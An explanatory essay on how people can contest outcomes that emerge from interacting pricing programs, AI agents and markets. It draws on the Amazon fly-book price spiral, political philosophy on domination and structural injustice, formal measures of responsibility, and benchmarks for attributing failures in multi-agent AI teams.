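# How to contest outcomes of interacting AI agents and markets that nobody decided

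## What a challenge needs and what an undecided outcome lacks

To contest an outcome is to bring a challenge that obliges someone to justify, change or reverse it. When a student contests a mark or a borrower contests a loan refusal, the challenge goes to the person or office that made the decision. Other outcomes have no such decision-maker. Prices can climb because many sellers' programs react to one another, and forty employers can reject the same job applicant because they all run similar screening software. Nobody need have wanted either result. These are emergent outcomes, which come from the separate actions of many agents (people, firms, programs or anything else that acts) without any agent choosing them or anyone's instructions specifying them. Someone who wants to challenge an emergent outcome has to work out what to object to and who has to answer.

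### The price of a book about flies

In the spring of 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab at Berkeley went to Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 textbook by Peter Lawrence that had gone out of print. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new ones, and the cheaper of the two cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he kept reloading the page until he saw the pattern. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. One full round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by

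0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

which is growth of almost 27% a round, or a doubling about every three rounds.

The multipliers closely match the prices Eisen recorded. Starting from profnath's $1,730,045.91, they give a bordeebook price of about $3,536,674 two rounds later, and Eisen saw $3,536,675.57. After eight more rounds, they give a price within $50 of the $23,698,655.93 peak, which bordeebook's copy reached on 18 April. By the next day somebody had noticed, and profnath dropped its price to $106.23 and bordeebook followed to $134.97. Nobody outside the two firms saw the spiral begin, but if it started from around those prices, it would have needed some 51 rounds to reach the peak, or a little over seven weeks at a round a day.

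Neither seller chose $23.7 million, and each rule makes sense alone. Eisen supposes that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. He guesses that bordeebook had no copy and counted on its better customer ratings to win an order. It would then have had to buy the book elsewhere, so it needed a margin over the other price. His post contains no explanation from either seller, but the arithmetic does not depend on their motives. Two such rules push prices up whenever the product of their multipliers is greater than one. Here the product was 1.2684, a number that was in neither program. With profnath's multiplier at 0.9983, any mark-up by bordeebook above 0.17% would have made prices rise. To stop the rise with bordeebook's mark-up at 27%, profnath would have had to undercut by more than 21%.

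### Authors and editors

The political philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes authorial from editorial control. People have authorial control when they make decisions or choose who makes them, as voters do. They have editorial control when they can challenge decisions that others have made. *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (Pettit 2002) links each kind of control to a kind of mistake. Elections guard against overlooking policies that the public's shared reasons would support, and contestation guards against adopting policies that those reasons do not support, such as a measure that serves a faction. Contestability therefore requires more than a right to complain, because a challenger needs "some prospect of success" in getting a decision amended or rejected.

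Pettit uses the editor metaphor to distinguish three kinds of control. A newspaper's editors have virtual control over the articles they leave alone, since they could have stopped them. They have inhibitory control when writers anticipate objections and hold back, and interventional control when they occasionally reject or rewrite a piece. All three presuppose a writer with a draft. Similarly, in his sketch of the Roman republic, the tribunes could veto the consuls' initiatives, but they needed an initiative to veto. Two decades later, Pettit (2024) uses much the same wording in *Democracy*, where his list of devices for controlling government includes those that let citizens or their proxies "contest proposals and decisions".

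Pettit writes about government, where there are plenty of proposals and decisions to contest. With the fly book, an editor has nothing to send back, because nobody drafted the $23.7 million price. Inhibitory control does not work on the pricing program either, since a program that multiplies by 1.270589 does not hold back for fear of an objection, although its owner might. The metaphor still applies to guidelines, which editors publish in advance so that they need not fight over every article. Pettit counts this as proactive contestation. A ceiling on what a pricing program may charge is a guideline of this kind, and it works even on a price that nobody proposed, provided that somebody has to obey it.

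### The five elements of a challenge

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw broke down a neighbouring idea in a similar spirit. Talk of accountability, argues Mashaw (2006), in *Accountability and Institutional Design*, is at bottom talk about the answers to six linked questions, and claims that some arrangement secures accountability make no sense until one has addressed them. For a challenge, five elements are enough:

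- an object, the thing that the challenger wants someone to justify, change or reverse;
- a respondent, the party that must answer;
- a standard, by which the object can turn out to be wrong;
- a forum, a body or procedure that hears both sides and can settle the matter;
- a remedy, something that would put things right and that someone is able to do.

A borrower whose bank has refused her a loan usually has all five things a challenge needs. The object is the refusal, and the respondent is the bank. The standard might be the bank's own lending criteria or a ban on discrimination, the forum might be an ombudsman or a court, and the remedy might be a fresh decision.

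The fly book case had a remedy but little else that a challenge needs. Either seller could have typed in a new price at any time, and on 19 April one of them apparently did, but a buyer had no way to make them do it. Each seller could truthfully have replied that its program had only responded to the other one. A buyer might have challenged bordeebook's rule instead of the price, but charging 27% more than the other copy is harmless when the other seller's price stays fixed. The nearest thing to a forum was Eisen's blog, which could embarrass the sellers but had no power to bind them.

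It is less clear what standard the prices violated. Both sellers had made a mistake by their own standards, since nobody buys a textbook for millions of dollars. But a buyer has no obvious right to a seller's competence, especially when used copies are listed on the same page for $35.54. Whether an outcome that nobody decided can wrong anyone is a separate question from whether anyone can challenge it, and the fly book is too absurd a case to test whether anyone can be wronged.

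People still look for a respondent when nobody decided the outcome. The AI Incident Database files *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) under the incident title "Amazon Algorithmic Pricing Allegedly Hiked up Price of Reference Book to Millions". Amazon ran the marketplace, but by Eisen's account the two pricing programs belonged to independent sellers and Amazon's own pricing played no part.

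Amazon has since taken on a role closer to a respondent's. In a thread on its seller forum, *Potential High Pricing Error*, a company representative explains that Amazon regularly monitors the prices in its stores. Amazon had deactivated a reseller's listing of a book at $10.95, which baffled the reseller because half a dozen other copies were on offer for $11 to $12. Another seller, Seller_wM0nLLkM8WJfx, in *What does this mean?*, lost a listing for $10 yarn and pasted in what reads like Amazon's notice. The notice classes offers far above recent prices as errors, and it also includes the line "Sellers are responsible for setting their own prices". Two undated complaints can't establish how often the monitoring goes wrong, but they do show that a seller whose listing is deactivated can dispute a decision made by Amazon, while a buyer who thinks that a price has drifted too high still has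 no decision to dispute.

### Definitions that start from a decision

Computer scientists and philosophers have recently tried to say exactly what makes an algorithm's output contestable. Two of the most careful attempts, both papers from 2026, begin with a decision about one person.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) formally defines contestability for decisions that depend on something the decision-maker cannot observe, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. The lender estimates the probability that she will repay from features such as her age, salary and use of credit, and approves the loan if the estimate exceeds a threshold. A rejection is "normatively contestable" if she would in fact have repaid. It is "epistemically contestable" if the true probability, given her correct features, is above the threshold,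 so that the lender has misjudged the evidence by its own rule. She can support her challenge by showing false data about her, further facts that would overturn the result, or conflicting predictions about her case from equally well-supported models. In every case, the standard comes from the lender's own principles. The paper acknowledges that one could also attack those principles but leaves this aside, partly because most disputes never reach a court and a decision-maker is easier to persuade by appealing to its own commitments.

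For the applicant with forty rejections, the definition yields forty separate questions, one for each employer. If every rejection is correct by that employer's rule, nothing is contestable, and the fact that all forty rejected her makes no difference. Similarity among the models even makes one of her three kinds of evidence harder to find, since an equally good model that would have accepted her is less likely to turn up among forty near-copies. The definition fits the fly book case even less well, because that case has no individual, no attribute to predict, and no threshold.

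In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define a decision as contestable when the person it concerns receives enough information to have grounds for demanding its revocation. They use "revocation" broadly, to include review, correction or running the procedure again. The definition is deliberately narrow. Whether a model should be used at all for a whole population is a question of "justification", where developers and the authorities that deploy the model bear the burden of proof. In contestation, the person affected has to find the error. Huang and Grote contrast their account with a broader one by Alfrink and colleagues, who want human intervention within "a procedural relationship between decision-subjects and human controllers". Even this broader account requires a controller, as does European data protection law, which both papers discuss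 and which gives people a right to contest "the decision".

None of this is an error in the two papers, which were written to help people with loan refusals and rejected job applications. One of their distinctions also applies to undecided outcomes. Huang and Grote separate a triggering standard (enough evidence of a possible error to open a review) from an overturn standard (enough to reverse the result). A buyer who had noticed the fly-book price spiral could have met a triggering standard with a week of screenshots, but would have needed much more evidence to establish which seller should change its pricing.

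### From fixed rules to AI agents

The booksellers' programs each appear to have followed one fixed rule, and Eisen could work out both rules from the prices. An AI agent, by contrast, plans and takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. It is a program, usually with a language model at its core (software that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text). Its owner might tell it to clear the stock at a decent margin and let it set the prices. An outsider would then have no fixed multiplier to work out, because the agent's next step can depend on everything it has read so far and may differ between two runs from the same start. Agents form a multi-agent system when they act in the same place, such as a marketplace or a shared body of code, and respond to what the others do, even if different companies run them and nobody meant them to form a system. They can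 also write to one another, which the booksellers' programs did not need to do. Eisen already suspected that a price spiral with more than two sellers would be harder to work out, and he was thinking of programs that only multiply prices.

### Hidden, preventable, or neither

"Nobody decided this" can describe quite different situations, and a challenger's prospects depend on which one she is in.

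Sometimes a decision exists, but the people it affects cannot see it. Eisen at first suspected a hidden decision, thinking that a graduate student with too much time was playing a joke. In 2020, high prices at the online retailer Wayfair set off allegations of a hidden scheme, which the company denied. Fortune (2020) asked pricing experts for more ordinary explanations and used the fly book as an example of what competing programs can do. People can see plans where there are none, and they can just as easily miss real ones. If profnath and bordeebook had agreed on their two multipliers, the page would have shown the same prices as it did. When a decision is hidden, a challenge still has an object and a respondent, and the challenger mainly lacks knowledge of them.

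The fly book's price is one of the outcomes that someone could have prevented but didn't. Eisen remarks that neither program had a "sanity check" on its prices. In CNN's report, *Amazon seller lists book at $23,698,655.93* (2011), Victor Rosenman, whose company Feedvisor sold pricing software to Amazon merchants, called it "a very basic mistake" and said a seller only has to set a floor and a ceiling to stop the bidding there. Rosenman had a product to defend, but he is plainly right on this point, since a ceiling in either program would have broken the loop. A challenger can therefore contest the failure to set a limit, even though nobody chose the price of $23.7 million. The respondent is whoever was in a position to set that limit, but the challenger still has to show that this party had a duty to someone to set it.

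Now suppose a thousand sellers, each on its own website, use programs that follow the prices around them, and each sets a sensible price ceiling. The general price level settles 10% above where it would otherwise have been. No single price is absurd enough to trip a ceiling. A seller that cuts its own price changes little beyond its own sales, and no platform sees the whole market. No one decided this outcome and no one was in a position to prevent it, so a challenger can't point even to an omission, only to the outcome itself. Before she can have a respondent, a law or contract has to create a duty-holder, meaning a body that must keep the outcome within set limits whoever caused it.

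Outcomes can move from one of these situations to another. If the thousand sellers were all on a single platform that records every price and can suspend a listing, somebody could have prevented the 10%. Real cases also mix the three. A price level may be due a little to a secret agreement, more to careless settings and most to nobody at all. A challenger therefore has good reason to look for the hidden decision first, since it is the only one of the three that ordinary appeals and lawsuits are set up to handle.

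## Deciding whether the outcome gives grounds for complaint

A challenger who has looked for a hidden decision and found none may still be poorer or out of work because of what many other people did. Before she asks who should answer for this, she needs to know whether she has a complaint or has only had bad luck. Political philosophers have argued about this question for fifty years, mostly with markets in mind, and the conclusions their arguments support are easy to confuse. An argument may show that the outcome is wrong, that a particular party must answer for it, or only that somebody ought to do something about it, as somebody should after a flood.

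### Hayek: nobody distributes

The economist and philosopher Friedrich Hayek made the best-known case against complaint in *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976). He argues that only conduct can be just or unjust. No one decides what a nurse or a banker earns in a market, because their earnings result from millions of separate purchases, job changes and guesses. He told a Sydney audience the same year, "There can be no distributive justice where no one distributes" (*Social Justice, Socialism and Democracy*). He did not claim that markets give people what they deserve. In his view, calling the pattern of incomes unjust is nonsense, much like speaking of "a moral stone" (quoted in Econlib's *Deontic Facts Agents and Hayek*).

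This draws on Hayek's idea of a spontaneous order. People follow general rules, such as leaving other people's property alone, and otherwise pursue their own aims with what they happen to know. The resulting pattern depends on facts that no rule-maker could have collected, so it is spontaneous even if a legislature wrote every rule.

Lister (2011), in *The 'Mirage' of Social Justice*, finds a gap in Hayek's argument. Hayek first says that we can call a state of affairs unjust if we hold someone responsible for "bringing it about or allowing it to come about". Two pages later, he counts only situations "created by human will" and drops the part about allowing. But if someone had a duty to prevent or relieve a person's poverty, the poverty would be unjust even though nobody aimed at it. Hayek himself accepts that the state may support people who cannot earn a living in the market. Even his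 narrower version exempts only results that nobody intended or foresaw, so a result that someone foresaw can still be unjust.

Lister also points to the people who write the rules. Legislatures can define property and contract in many ways that leave a working market. Some of these do more than others for the people at the bottom, and choosing among them is conduct. Lister borrows two examples from the philosopher David Miller. Bans on discrimination in hiring and on price-fixing cartels both change what the market produces without abolishing it.

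Hayek's remaining argument is practical. No agent has enough knowledge and power to bring about or prevent particular results of a social process, as Econlib summarises him, and anyone who tries to fix each person's share will wreck the order that produces the goods. This is a serious objection to demands for a particular income or price. It has much less force against demands for a ceiling or a change in the rules, though how much depends on the case. A ministry that could never work out the right price of tin may still be able to tell that a river is becoming poisonous. Hayek therefore gives good reason to deny that a pattern is wrong merely because it is unequal, but his own first formulation still allows that a party that let the pattern arise may have to answer for it.

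### Pettit: holdings as an environment

Philip Pettit, whose idea of editorial control depends on people challenging decisions, reaches a similar conclusion about markets by a different route. He belongs to the republican tradition, in which freedom means having no master. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) traces the idea to Rome, where the law protected a free person's standard range of choices, whatever other people wanted. A slave lacked that protection, even if a kind master gave him wide latitude. On this view, you dominate someone if you have the power to interfere in their choices without being under their control, even if you never use it.

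In "Freedom in the Market" (2006), Pettit asks whether the distribution of property can dominate people in this way. When holdings result from people's unintended adjustments to one another, he compares them to a natural environment. A mountain range limits where people can go, and a drought limits what they can grow, but neither dominates anyone. An unequal distribution of property may likewise reduce what people can do with their freedom. Pettit allows that this may be grounds for complaint, but he denies that the distribution dominates anyone.

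The comparison holds only to the extent that the holdings are the unintended result of many adjustments. If a group of landowners had arranged them to keep everyone else dependent, the pattern would reflect their will. Pettit's wider confidence in markets also assumes competition. Bryan (2022), in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, explains the reasoning: everyone's preferences together set the price, and a worker can easily leave an employer who tries to exploit him, so nobody is at anyone else's mercy. This conclusion doesn't follow if leaving is difficult.

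The government must not dominate anyone either, and a state that assigned property as it pleased would do so in the ordinary way. Comparing property to the natural environment is awkward for a republican, because a legislature can change property law but not a drought. An essay on the Oxford politics blog OxPol contrasts the libertarian view, in which the law merely protects a natural relation between owner and thing, with the republican view, in which ownership presupposes law, even if only informal custom. Property law isn't a form of domination, provided that citizens control it, but people with a complaint about who owns what can take it to the legislature.

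Pettit also says that small obstructions can add up to interference. If so, a challenger will want to know whether obstructions by people with no common purpose can also add up this way.

### Two plants and a fisherman

Jaarte's *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives* argues that diffuse collectives can dominate people, and uses an invented case to show it. Alice and Andy own chemical plants on opposite banks of a river, and Bart fishes downstream. Both plants are about to dump waste. Neither plant's waste would harm the fish alone, but the two together form a poison. Alice and Andy have not consulted each other and may not know of each other. Each tells Bart that they will dump the waste unless he covers the $1,000 monthly cost of disposing of it another way. Bart has no legal recourse and cannot afford to lose the fishing, so he pays one of them.

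Neither Alice nor Andy can make Bart pay, because he can pay the other instead. Pettit holds that a dominating party is always an agent and "cannot just be a system or network or whatever". Nobody dominates Bart by that test, but he is losing $12,000 a year and has no reasonable way out.

Jaarte's answer is that Alice and Andy dominate him as a diffuse collective, a term he takes from the philosopher Stephanie Collins for people whose similar actions have a joint effect although they share no plan or organisation. By his definition, an identifiable diffuse collective dominates someone if and only if its members share a behavioural propensity that constitutes uncontrolled interference with that person's basic liberties. The definition needs unpacking:

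- Members share a propensity if it would be rational for each of them, given their own aims and beliefs, to react to the same trigger in the same way. Here they dump waste if Bart doesn't pay. Some members may fail to act on it.
- The collective is identifiable if a familiar public category, in this case pollution, covers what its members do. Without this condition the plants' customers might count as dominators too, since they keep the plants in business.
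- The propensity constitutes interference if enough members will predictably act on it to change what the victim can rationally do. None of them has to intend that effect.
- The interference is uncontrolled if the victim cannot force enough of the members to consider her interests and has no comparable power over them.
- Basic liberties include political ones, such as voting without fear of retaliation, and the resources a person needs to function in her society, such as an income and housing.

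The condition about comparable power matters because everyone in a large economy depends on crowds of strangers. If all such dependence counted as domination, we would have to condemn every society larger than a village. Jaarte counts dependence as domination only where it runs one way. Voters who lose an election are likewise not dominated, because each of them has as much power as each voter on the winning side.

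He argues mainly by imagining that Alice and Andy had planned the whole thing together. That would be ordinary domination by a group, yet Bart would have the same options as before, and his livelihood would still be in the hands of people he cannot hold to account. The conspiracy would change how much we blame Alice and Andy. But republicans object to domination because of what it does to the standing of the person under it, and they already accept that a dominator may be blameless. For example, a gentle giant who lives beside an unprotected village dominates the villagers whether he likes it or not.

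This seems right about Bart's side, but it departs from Pettit, for whom a dominator needs only the capacity to interfere. Jaarte counts only the propensities that members of a collective actually have, because otherwise any crowd that might conceivably turn on someone would already dominate her. His account therefore doesn't treat merely possible collective power as domination, although protection against merely possible power is much of what made the republican idea distinctive. Jaarte accepts this loss, and he doesn't mind if sceptics prefer to say "quasi-domination".

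The River case is also easier to challenge than many real ones, because Alice or Andy could each end Bart's trouble alone by disposing of their own waste at their own expense. None of the thousand sellers whose programs follow one another's prices could undo the 10% rise alone. Jaarte's definition could still cover them if they were landlords and the rise left some tenants unable to pay their rent, but it would not cover a 10% rise in the price of novelty mugs. Jaarte himself applies it to investors who would each move their money abroad if a government raised taxes.

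If Jaarte is right, the outcome is an injustice, but it is less obvious who must answer for it. A diffuse collective has no common will, so it cannot justify or reverse anything. He describes a crowd that hurries out of a building after a fire alarm and injures a wheelchair user, although nobody in it was careless. He thinks a just society should try to prevent such injuries and compensate the people who suffer them. On this reasoning, any claim Bart has is against his society, which in practice means the state.

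### Young: responsibility without blame

Jaarte cites the political theorist Iris Marion Young for the idea of injustice without a culprit. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because the owner is redeveloping the building. The flats she can afford are far from her job. When she finally finds one, the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, which she doesn't have, so she and her children face homelessness. Nobody in the story has broken the law, and most of the people she deals with treat her decently. Young argues that the wrong lies in Sandy's position, which she would have shared with many others however well each landlord behaved. Young calls this structural injustice, which occurs when social processes put large groups of people under threat of domination or deprivation while opening up opportunities for others.

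Young thinks the usual way of assigning responsibility fails here. Courts look back for the party whose act caused the harm, and when they find it they clear everyone else. She proposes that everyone whose actions contribute to the process shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. This responsibility is forward-looking and carries no blame for having taken part. What each person should do depends on their position, including how much influence they have.

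So Young thinks the outcome is wrong and that a great many people should do something about it, but she gives Sandy very little to use against any one of them. A landlord who hears Sandy's complaint can agree with all of it and point out that he shares his duty with the whole city, most of which has done nothing either. In her foreword to the book, Martha Nussbaum raises a related objection, arguing that someone who had a duty to act and let the time for action pass is now at fault for that. This amendment helps a challenger when an outcome keeps coming back, because a party that could have changed the process after the first occasion must explain why it still hadn't by the fifth. The case against any one party is still weak, though, when millions share the duty.

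### Dominators, regulators and enablers

In *The Capitalist Cage*, Vrousalis argues that structural domination still involves particular agents. On his account, every case has a dominator, a dominated person and a regulator that upholds the relation between them, though the dominators need no common plan. He imagines a man who finds a woman in a pit and demands an extortionate price to pull her out. If anyone might have fallen in, the man's power over her is merely personal. If a third party pushes women, and only women, into pits, the domination becomes structural, and Vrousalis calls that third party a regulator.

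Vrousalis rejects the idea that a structure can itself dominate. A cathedral's roof helps give the walls their power to support one another, but the roof doesn't have that power itself. Similarly, a prison guard has to do what the prison requires, but it is the guard who dominates the prisoner. A regulator's conduct must express the relation of power, so helping to cause domination isn't enough to make someone a regulator. Someone who trips over a wire and accidentally causes the death of a feminist leader has helped patriarchy survive without upholding it. Vrousalis leaves open whether a regulator must also be to blame.

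A challenger might direct the complaint at a regulator, since somebody allows dumping in Bart's river and has given him no claim against it. But Vrousalis also counts roles and internalised norms as regulators, and these can't answer a complaint. His definition also requires at least one dominator. Jaarte objects to accounts of this sort because neither Alice nor Andy dominates Bart alone, so the regulator has nothing to regulate.

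*Up Close and Personal* defends the older view that only an agent with a choice can dominate, using employment as its example. Alex Gourevitch, a historian of republican ideas about labour, had argued that a worker has many masters, because every owner who is ready to defend the present distribution of property helps force her to work for one of them. The paper's reply is that these owners enable domination without being dominators. If enabling were enough, a worker who would uphold the property laws that compel her to seek a wage would count as one of her own masters, and a list of masters that included her would be of little use.

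The political theorist Michael Thompson objected that even the employer does not dominate his workers, because competition dictates what he does. The paper answers that competition dictates much less than Thompson supposes. An employer can still choose whether to harass his staff, and he can accept a lower profit. A choice is involuntary only if every alternative is unacceptable, and a lower profit, unlike starvation, is acceptable. The same answer applies to any firm that says it merely followed the market. Jaarte rejects the related excuse that the outcome would have happened anyway, since a killer is still a murderer even if someone else would have killed the victim a moment later.

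Yet the paper's more useful claim is that identifying the dominator matters less than people think. Under nineteenth-century British marriage law, a husband who campaigned for reform and never used his legal powers still dominated his wife. An unmarried man who loudly defended that law was more to blame, though he had no wife to dominate. A challenger may therefore find that the party with power over her, the party at fault and the party able to change the rules are all different, and she mostly needs the one able to change the rules.

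A defender of the personal account objects to background conditions because they put people in somebody's power, so the account runs into trouble when those conditions never produce a master. By the paper's reasoning, towns that rewrite their laws in the hope of attracting a new Amazon headquarters are inviting a dominator. But Bart isn't inviting anyone to dominate him, and he can switch his payments between Alice and Andy every month. A defender of the personal account has to either say that he is unlucky in his neighbours or find a different name for his complaint.

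### Four grounds that name no wrongdoer

A challenger can state at least four grounds for complaint without saying who did wrong, even though philosophers disagree about what "domination" means. Some of these grounds prove more than others.

The simplest ground for complaint is a breached limit. Suppose the law capped the amount of poison in Bart's river and made a river authority responsible for keeping within it. Bart could complain as soon as a reading exceeded the cap, without knowing that Alice and Andy exist. A cap on each plant's discharge would not help him, since each discharge is harmless alone. The limit makes the outcome itself wrong, and the authority must answer for it. Even Hayek's first formulation fits, because the authority allowed the breach to happen. But most legal limits apply to conduct, so often nobody will have set one for the outcome. Exceeding a cap also proves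 only a breach, so anyone who thinks the cap itself is too strict or too lax needs a separate argument.

She can also plead a preventable harm by describing the harm, a change that would have avoided it, and roughly what that change would have cost. This ground relies on Lister's reply to Hayek and on Jaarte's contrast between a natural disaster and a harm that people could have avoided. The fly book case had an easy fix but no apparent harm, since there is no sign that anyone paid $23.7 million. By itself, this ground shows only that something should be done, so she still has to find a party with a duty to do it.

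A challenger can complain that she has lost protection against other people's power, even if she has so far got by. She argues that she depends on something other people control, that she has no acceptable alternative, and that she can't make them take her interests into account. Bryan draws on two philosophers for what counts as acceptable. G. A. Cohen rules out an option that is both worse than the one on offer and particularly bad, and Serena Olsaretti rules out one that sacrifices a basic need. Bryan thinks that acceptable alternatives are not enough if a person can do productive work only with other people's cooperation or permission. Jaarte notes that where a powerful person never interferes, the disrespect comes from the state and others who leave him free to interfere. The challenger can therefore take her complaint to whoever could restore the protection. Others may dispute the basis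 of her complaint, since Niko Kolodny (2023) has challenged the role that republicans give to non-domination in deciding what the law should do for citizens.

The applicant with forty rejections has a different ground, arbitrary exclusion. The case for competitive markets assumes that someone whom one employer treats badly can go to another. Suppose that all forty employers' software marks her down for a year she spent nursing a parent. If only one did, she would lose an afternoon and apply elsewhere, but with all forty she has no other employer to try. She has to show that the reason they share has nothing to do with the work. A pilot without a licence, for example, would have no grounds for complaint even if forty airlines rejected him. She also has to show that together the refusals close off a large part of the jobs she could do.

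## Tracing the outcome to agents and knowing when to stop

Even with a ground for complaint, the applicant with forty rejections still needs to know whom to complain to. She could write to the employers, the companies that sold them the screening software, or whoever decides what such software may take into account. To choose, she needs to establish what each agent, and each person or organisation behind it, contributed to the outcome. This is called attribution, and it has four steps.

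1. List the agents that acted and who runs each of them. The applicant's list has forty employers on it, but perhaps only two or three software suppliers.
2. Join the records. With everybody's logs in one sequence, an investigator can follow a price or a score from the agent that produced it to the agents that used it.
3. Ask what would have happened without each agent, or if it had acted differently.
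4. Look behind the pattern for somebody who designed the agents, operates the place where they meet, or sets the rules they follow.

How far she gets with the list depends on where the agents met. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. A company that governs every agent can write the list itself. The operator of a shared marketplace can probably compile one from its accounts, but on the open internet there may be nobody who can.

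### When no single agent makes the difference

The usual way to take the third step is the "but for" test, under which an agent contributed if the harm would not have happened without its action. The test works on the fly book. The price would not have spiraled without profnath's program, or without bordeebook's, so both contributed. It also works on Bart's river, where it takes the waste of both plants to poison the fish. But it fails if there is a third plant and the waste from any two is enough to poison them. If Alice had kept her waste, the other two plants would have killed the fish anyway. The same is true of each of the other owners, so the test clears all three even though their waste killed the fish.

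Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, handle such redundant causes by asking a different question. They ask how much else would have had to be different before this agent's action became decisive, meaning that a change in it alone would have changed the outcome. Let k be the smallest number of other changes that would make the action decisive. Its degree of responsibility is then

1/(k + 1),

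or 0 if the action was not a cause at all.

In their example, Mr B beats Mr G 11–0 in a vote. If one voter switches, B still wins 10–1, so by the "but for" test nobody caused his victory. But if five of the others had voted for G, the count would have been 6–5, and one more switch would have elected G. So k = 5, and each of the eleven voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If B wins 6–5, any one of his six voters could have reversed the result. Then k = 0 and each of the six has a degree of 1, while G's five voters have 0. Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure at least roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

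The same reasoning covers any outcome that needs m equal contributions and gets n. Once n − m of them are gone, each remaining one is decisive, so every contributor's degree is 1/(n − m + 1). Bart's three plants each have a degree of 1/2. If a hundred plants lined the river and any two could poison it, each would have a degree of 1/99.

A challenger should be careful with these numbers, because they depend on how she words her complaint. Suppose the thousand sellers whose prices have settled 10% too high all count equally and would not react to one another's changes. If she complains that the average price is at least 10% too high, any one seller could bring the excess down to 9.99% by returning to its old price, so every seller has a degree of 1. If she complains that it is at least 5% too high, 500 other sellers would have to return to their old prices before one more seller's return could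 bring the excess below 5%. Each seller's degree then drops to 1/501, even though the sellers' behavior is the same.

The degree of responsibility also depends on what the record includes. Chockler and Halpern borrow an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits it first. If the record shows only who threw, both are causes, each with a degree of 1/2. If it also shows whose rock arrived first, Suzy still has 1/2 but Billy has 0. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) accepts that a case does not necessarily have one right model.

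The degrees also don't add up to one. They total 6 in the 6–5 vote and 11/6 in the 11–0 vote, so a tribunal couldn't use them to divide compensation. It would need something like the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the difference an agent makes over all the orders in which the agents could have joined in. This gives each of B's voters 1/6 in the 6–5 vote and 1/11 in the 11–0 vote, and the shares always sum to one. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) uses shares of this kind to trace harmful patterns in simulated groups of agents.

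Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what the agent knew. In one example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and none of them knows which. The marksman who fired the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, because as far as each could tell, he had a one in ten chance of being the one who killed the prisoner. Chockler and Halpern add that in legal arguments, what someone should have known may matter more than what that person knew. Their definitions also leave out the agent's intentions and alternatives, so a high degree of responsibility or blame does not show that the agent did wrong.

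The measure is more useful for the fourth step. Suppose the applicant claims that someone with her record should get at least five interviews from forty applications, and she got none. Four other employers would have had to invite her before one more invitation could make the difference, so each employer's degree is 1/5. But if all forty use one supplier's model, and only its penalty for the year she spent nursing a parent kept her out, then changing that penalty would have been enough by itself, so the supplier's choice has a degree of 1. An investigator who tests only the agents on the list, and not what they share, will miss the supplier's role.

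### Responsibility voids

Sometimes nobody is responsible for an outcome, even when the record is complete. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees call this a responsibility void, in which a group of people brings about an outcome for which no member is morally responsible. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome only if she acted as an autonomous agent, able to form intentions and plans; her action contributed causally to the outcome; and she had a reasonable opportunity to do something less likely to contribute. A void arises when every member of the group fails at least one of these conditions, though not necessarily the same one.

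Redundancy alone does not create a void in this sense. For Braham and van Hees, an action contributes if it was a necessary part of some set of actions that was sufficient for the outcome. Each voter in the 11–0 election meets this test, since her vote and any five others would have elected B. When people are excused, it is usually because of the third condition. Each of the thousand sellers could have stopped following its rivals' prices, so there is a void only if this was too much to ask of every one of them. *Up Close and Personal* argued that an employer who could have accepted a lower profit had an acceptable alternative, and by that reasoning many of the sellers had one too.

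AI agents make responsibility voids more likely. A pricing agent is hardly a moral agent, so it fails the first condition. Its owner might fail the third, if nobody could have predicted that this agent would push prices up among these particular rivals. The owner has a much weaker excuse once it has seen the result and left the agent running. A void concerns only moral responsibility, so the law can still require somebody to answer for the outcome, as a river authority might have to answer for a poison level it did nothing to cause.

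### How often the tracing succeeds

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested attribution on teams of AI agents that failed at a shared task. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 such teams. Three experts read the logs and marked, for each failure, the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success and the agent that made it. This took them about 84 hours in total, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

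Zhang and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-4o, look for the same mistakes in the logs. It picked the right agent in 53.5% of the failures when it read the whole log at once, and the right step in 14.2% when it went through the log step by step. No single method achieved both results. Random guessing would have found the right agent in 29% of failures for teams assembled by a program, and in 12% for a more elaborate team built by hand. For the program-assembled teams, reading the whole log at once found the right step less often than guessing would have. On the longest logs, which had around a hundred steps, every method's accuracy at finding the right step fell to nearly zero.

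Methods have improved a lot since. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) first map which steps relied on which earlier steps, then follow suspected errors along that map. They tested this on Who&When and on a sample from the newer Who&When Pro dataset. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 1,140 failures whose logs average 156 steps. The table gives each group's best reported results.

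| Failures tested | Right agent | Right step | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, methods of 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Who&When, methods of 2026 | 72.3% | 52.7% | Deng and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro, sample of 300 | 85.4% | 80.3% | Deng and colleagues |
| LongRCA, long logs | 51.1% | 24.1% | *LongRCA Bench* |

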